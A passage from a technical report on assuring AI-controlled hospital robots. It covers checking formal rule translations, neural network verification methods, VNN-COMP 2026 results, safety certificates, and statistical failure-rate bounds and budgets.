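When translations disagree, a solver can search for a run that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two lift formulas, it could return a run in which someone silences the bell before the all-clear, or one in which the all-clear comes while the bell is still ringing. In the second run, the longer formula allows the lift and the shorter one forbids it. A fire officer can say what the robot should do in each case without reading any logic. Amazon's service produces counterexamples of this kind for ambiguous translations. Newcomb and Ochoa similarly suggest showing formulas as timelines, and they had their models link each part of a formula to the words it came from.

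Some questions need a person's judgement because the text doesn't answer them. In a case study by An and colleagues, Ryanair's refund policy didn't make clear whether passengers who took a flight delayed by five hours could still claim a refund. After reviewers spent several person-hours on corrections, wrong approvals on 62 test decisions fell from two to none, and recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller in practice.

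Large documents are much harder to review carefully. Amazon's tool turned 274 pages of text into 1,467 rules. At two minutes per rule, reading them once would take about 49 hours, and many mistakes only appear when two rules interact. Once people have approved a fixed set of rules, they don't need to reread the translation whenever the hospital installs a new planner, though they do need to look again for loopholes that the old planner never found.

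Automatic checks can find rules that do nothing. If the robot's software reports "fire_alarm" but the formula refers to "alarm", the condition never becomes true, so the formula holds in every run without protecting anyone. A program can flag the mismatched name or search for a run in which the condition is true. Such checks would not have caught Tan's loose contract, because a negative answer would have violated it.

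For rules like that, engineers have to look for bad behaviour that the rules allow. They could give a capable model all the rules and ask it for a plan that obeys them and still hurts someone. A stronger model should be better at this, so the ability that makes weak rules more dangerous could also help engineers find them before they deploy the robot.

Missing rules are the hardest to find by studying the rules, so it helps to start from possible accidents. The researchers who wrote the 88-rule medical policy extended a model's first draft with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system can cause harm. It also helps to forbid whatever the rules don't mention. Mondl and colleagues' Cedar policy seems to do the opposite, since it includes a rule called "default_allow". If the hospital instead lists the only rooms its robot may enter, the robot will miss a delivery when a ward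 is left off the list, but it will also stay out of a scanner room that nobody thought about.

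## Proofs and statistical bounds on the neural component itself

A gate's proof holds whatever the language model outputs, so the hospital learns nothing from it about how the model or the vision network will behave. To find out, engineers can either prove a property of a network from its weights or test the network many times and calculate a bound on its failure rate.

### What a verifier proves

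Once training ends, a network is a fixed function Φ. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual statement of the verification problem. For a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, the verifier has to show that

for every x in X: Φ(x) is not in S

X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in each colour value, and S might contain every answer except "person". Testing can't settle this because X contains too many images to try.

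A very small network shows how a verifier does it. Suppose the delivery robot sets its speed from the distance d to the nearest obstacle, using two neurons:

speed = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1)

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The hospital wants a proof that the speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s at any distance from 0 to 2 metres. *Interval bound propagation* calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn, then combines them:

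| Distance (m) | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The first row gives an upper bound of 2 m/s, which is too high to prove the property. The network never outputs 2 m/s, because the first neuron would have to receive a distance of 2 metres while the second receives 1 metre or less, and both receive the same distance. Interval bounds do not account for this shared input.

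*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. The range from 0 to 1 metre passes. The bounds for the range from 1 to 2 metres are still too loose, so the verifier splits it again, and both halves pass. The three ranges that passed cover every distance, so the property is proved.

A verifier can also split the problem into cases by whether a neuron is on (its input is positive) or off. If both neurons are on, the speed is d − (d − 1), or exactly 1. For each combination of on and off neurons, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 neurons there can be up to about 10⁹⁰, so verifiers rely on good bounds to rule out most of them.

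### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-hard. One way to see this is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. In the 3-SAT problem, each clause has three parts, such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(b − a − c)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can add up these outputs for all the clauses. For each variable x it can also calculate x − ReLU(2x − 1), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends, so a second output can detect values that are neither true nor false. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero.

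A verifier that quickly answered every such question would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and no known method does this. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. These verifiers produce sound proofs but sometimes return no answer.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

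### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP. The previous year's ranking had seven, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

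α,β-CROWN, which combines branch-and-bound with tighter bounds than the intervals above, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
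| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots which way to turn. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

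The vision transformers were harder to verify. The property was that no change of up to 1/255 in the colour values alters the classification. α,β-CROWN settled 61.5% of the tasks. This figure partly reflects the choice of tasks, since the benchmark's organisers left out images that a simpler method could already verify.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This is weak evidence that it is better, because the benchmark leaves out most images with a known counterexample. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" could therefore score 100%. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

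Relying on these proofs therefore means trusting the verifiers. α,β-CROWN also gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had Claude Code write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that the verifiers no longer need to be trusted. A proof also may not hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their analysis while the network runs on rounded numbers.

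### Why size is only part of the difficulty

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's neurons can't switch between on and off. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so splitting the input range works well.

The type of network also affects how hard it is to verify. Transformers multiply variables together, which is harder to bound than ReLU. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their values to +1 and −1. On the drone networks, which have only 275 parameters, the third-placed tool, PyRAT, found eight counterexamples but no proofs. One benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter to make networks harder to verify without changing the function they compute.

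Current language and robot models are still much larger than these networks. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 58 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and over 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. The robot policy π0.5 has roughly 3 billion parameters. Both models are built on transformers. A hospital would want to know how they behave on all possible inputs, not just on tiny changes to one image.

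Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier which treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that verification needs a set of inputs with some structure, such as a simple grammar.

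Researchers have proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. Attention determines how strongly the network connects one token to another. The bounds hold for small changes to a few sample inputs and don't cover the text that GPT-2 generates.

Even with a much faster verifier, someone would have to define the unsafe set S, and nobody knows how to formally define a failure such as misunderstanding the nurse. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue against trying to prove a whole foundation model correct and recommend verifying the parts of a system whose correctness people can state precisely.

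### Why retraining breaks the proof

The weights are part of the theorem. Suppose retraining changes the robot's speed network to

speed = ReLU(d) − 0.4 × ReLU(d − 1)

At distances up to 1 metre, the new network behaves exactly like the old one. At 2 metres it outputs 1.6 m/s, which breaks the limit. The old proof is still correct for the old network, but it does not cover the new one because the two networks compute different functions.

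A harmless change can also require new work. If the 0.4 were 0.9, the speed would never exceed 1.1 m/s, but the interval bound for distances from 1.5 to 2 metres would be 1.55, so the verifier would have to split that range again. Engineers can start from the old splits, which may save time, but they have to recalculate every bound. Similarly, each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks is a separate problem in the competition, even when the property is the same.

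Rerunning the verifier on a small network after each update may take only a few minutes. The larger problem is that the updated network may not have the property, or that the verifier may run out of time.

### Certificates for learned controllers

The speed limit concerns one output at a time. To show that a robot stays safe over a long run, engineers can look for a *safety certificate*, a function h that is non-negative only in safe states and stays non-negative as the robot moves. If π is the learned controller and next(x, u) is the state that follows x after command u, the verifier checks two conditions:

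h(x) ≥ 0 ⇒ x is safe
h(x) ≥ 0 ⇒ h(next(x, π(x))) ≥ 0

By induction, a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 is safe at every later step. The control barrier functions used in safety filters rely on the same idea, but here h can be a network too, and the proof is about one particular controller.

The 2026 competition included 12 learned certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six valid and finding counterexamples to the other six, so a learned certificate needs checking before anyone relies on it. The drone benchmark uses a related certificate, a Lyapunov function, to show that the drone returns to a stable state. Its proofs apply to a small network that approximates the drone's physics, and someone has to show separately that the real drone behaves like that network.

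If the hospital retrains π, the first condition still holds because it doesn't involve π, but the hospital must check the second again. The old certificate may well pass with the new controller, in which case the hospital doesn't need to find another one.

Even if that check fails, the old proof still shows that the old controller's command is safe in every state where h ≥ 0. Engineers can therefore keep the old controller as the backup in a Simplex architecture, with h ≥ 0 marking the recoverable states, and the guarantee then extends to any new controller.

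### Bounding a failure rate by testing

Testing works for networks of any size. If a model fails with probability p on each delivery, independently, the chance of no failures in n deliveries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who observe no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5%. The remaining values go up to about

3 / n

After 3,000 deliveries without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million deliveries without a failure. The calculation doesn't involve the number of parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters needs as many test deliveries as one with a thousand.

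However, as with conformal calibration, the tests have to resemble real use, and a patient attacker can search for the one request in a million that fails.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues that standard bounds don't directly apply to language-model agents, because each step depends on the earlier ones. This dependence is a good reason not to count 100 steps of one delivery as 100 independent tests. It matters less if engineers count complete deliveries, each with a fresh context and a randomly chosen request. The paper also treats the random choice of tokens as a source of instability, but a fixed model with fixed settings can choose tokens randomly and still have a stable failure rate.

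A new model has its own failure rate, so the hospital has to run the deliveries again. It can reuse the old requests if the new model didn't train on them.

### Probabilistic contracts

Several proposals from 2026 put such rates into contracts. Agent Behavioral Contracts, as the three-layer paper describes them, specify that an agent meets a requirement with probability at least p over windows of k steps, with confidence 1 − δ. For example, if a contract specifies 99% for every 20-step window, the guarantee for a 200-step run is only 90%, because the run contains ten windows.

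The three-layer paper divides an agent's safety into three contracts. The first covers whether the plan is authorised and follows policy, the second whether the robot is in conditions for which it is certified, and the third whether it moves safely. The *union bound* combines them:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃)

where Fᵢ means that contract i fails. The paper's illustrative success rates are 95%, 90% and 92%, so the failure rates add up to 23% and the system is safe at least 77% of the time. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 78.7%. The union bound is slightly lower because it holds however the failures are related.

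One weak layer is hard to compensate for. If the second contract's success rate drops to 75%, the overall bound falls to 62%, and increasing the other two contracts' rates to 99% raises it only to 73%.

The paper's more optimistic figures need caution. It adds the probabilities that two layers fail together and presents the result, 83.0%, as a better lower bound. That formula gives an upper bound, and the paper's own exact calculation gives 82.6%, which is below that supposed lower bound. A second formula that should also be exact gives 85.7%, so the example's assumed numbers are inconsistent.

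As with perception errors, failures that coincide affect fewer runs but make cross-checks less useful. If one model checks another's work and they fail independently at rates of 5% and 10%, both fail 0.5% of the time. That rate can rise to 5% if both use the same language model and make the same mistakes.

### A failure budget for the hospital

The hospital could allow a total failure rate of 0.5% per delivery and divide it among the parts of the robot. The numbers here are invented:

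| Failure | Budget per delivery | After a change of language model |
|---|---|---|
| The language model misunderstands the request | 0.40% | Measure again |
| The vision network misses a person | 0.05% | Measure again if the routes change |
| The prescription database is wrong | 0.04% | Keep |
| The brakes fail | 0.01% | Keep |
| **Total** | **0.50%** | |

The three-layer paper concludes that the structure of the contracts carries over after a model change, but engineers have to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. This is right for any layer that the language model affects. The brakes don't depend on the language model, but the vision network's rate can change if the new model chooses different routes.

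If the new language model fails on only 0.1% of deliveries, the total falls to 0.2%. If it fails on 0.6%, the robot exceeds its overall budget even if nothing else fails. Showing that the language model meets its 0.40% budget takes about 750 deliveries without a failure, while showing that the vision network meets its 0.05% budget takes about 6,000.

The uncertainty also adds up. If engineers estimate each of the four rates with 95% confidence, they can be only 80% confident that all four bounds are correct. To be 95% confident in all four, they need 98.75% confidence in each, which raises the number of deliveries needed from 750 to about 1,100.

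### Can small verified networks do the critical work?

Verifiers work well on small networks, so engineers could give the critical decisions to small verified networks and use large models only for advice. Zheng and colleagues support the Simplex version of this design, which uses a simple, verified controller as the backup. They also cite an emergency braking system whose learned controller researchers verified together with a model of the vehicle.

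This answer is convincing for collisions, where the inputs are a few distances and speeds and the unsafe states are easy to define. In many such cases, though, ordinary code would work without any network.

A proof about the neural component is less convincing when the critical decision depends on recognising something. One benchmark in the competition checks whether an indoor robot's image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 tasks, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot travelling at 1 m/s covers in ten microseconds.

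Training a network to be verifiable can also make it less accurate. One classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories was 85% accurate on its test images. For 60% of the images, a verifier proved that the answer was correct and that changes of up to 2/255 in pixel values couldn't alter it. When researchers trained the same design to withstand changes of 8/255, accuracy fell to 58% and the proven share fell to 35%.

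Small verified networks could also screen the requests that reach a large model. The safeNLP benchmark contains two classifiers for this purpose, each with about 4,000 parameters. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. Two tools settled all 1,080 properties, but 662 of them were false, so verification mostly revealed weaknesses. The classifiers get their input from Sentence-BERT, a much larger network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Each proof starts from those numbers and covers only a limited range of values, so it doesn't apply to a rephrased question that Sentence-BERT places outside that range.

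Advice can be critical too, because even a perfectly verified controller can't correct a large model that sends the robot to the wrong bed.
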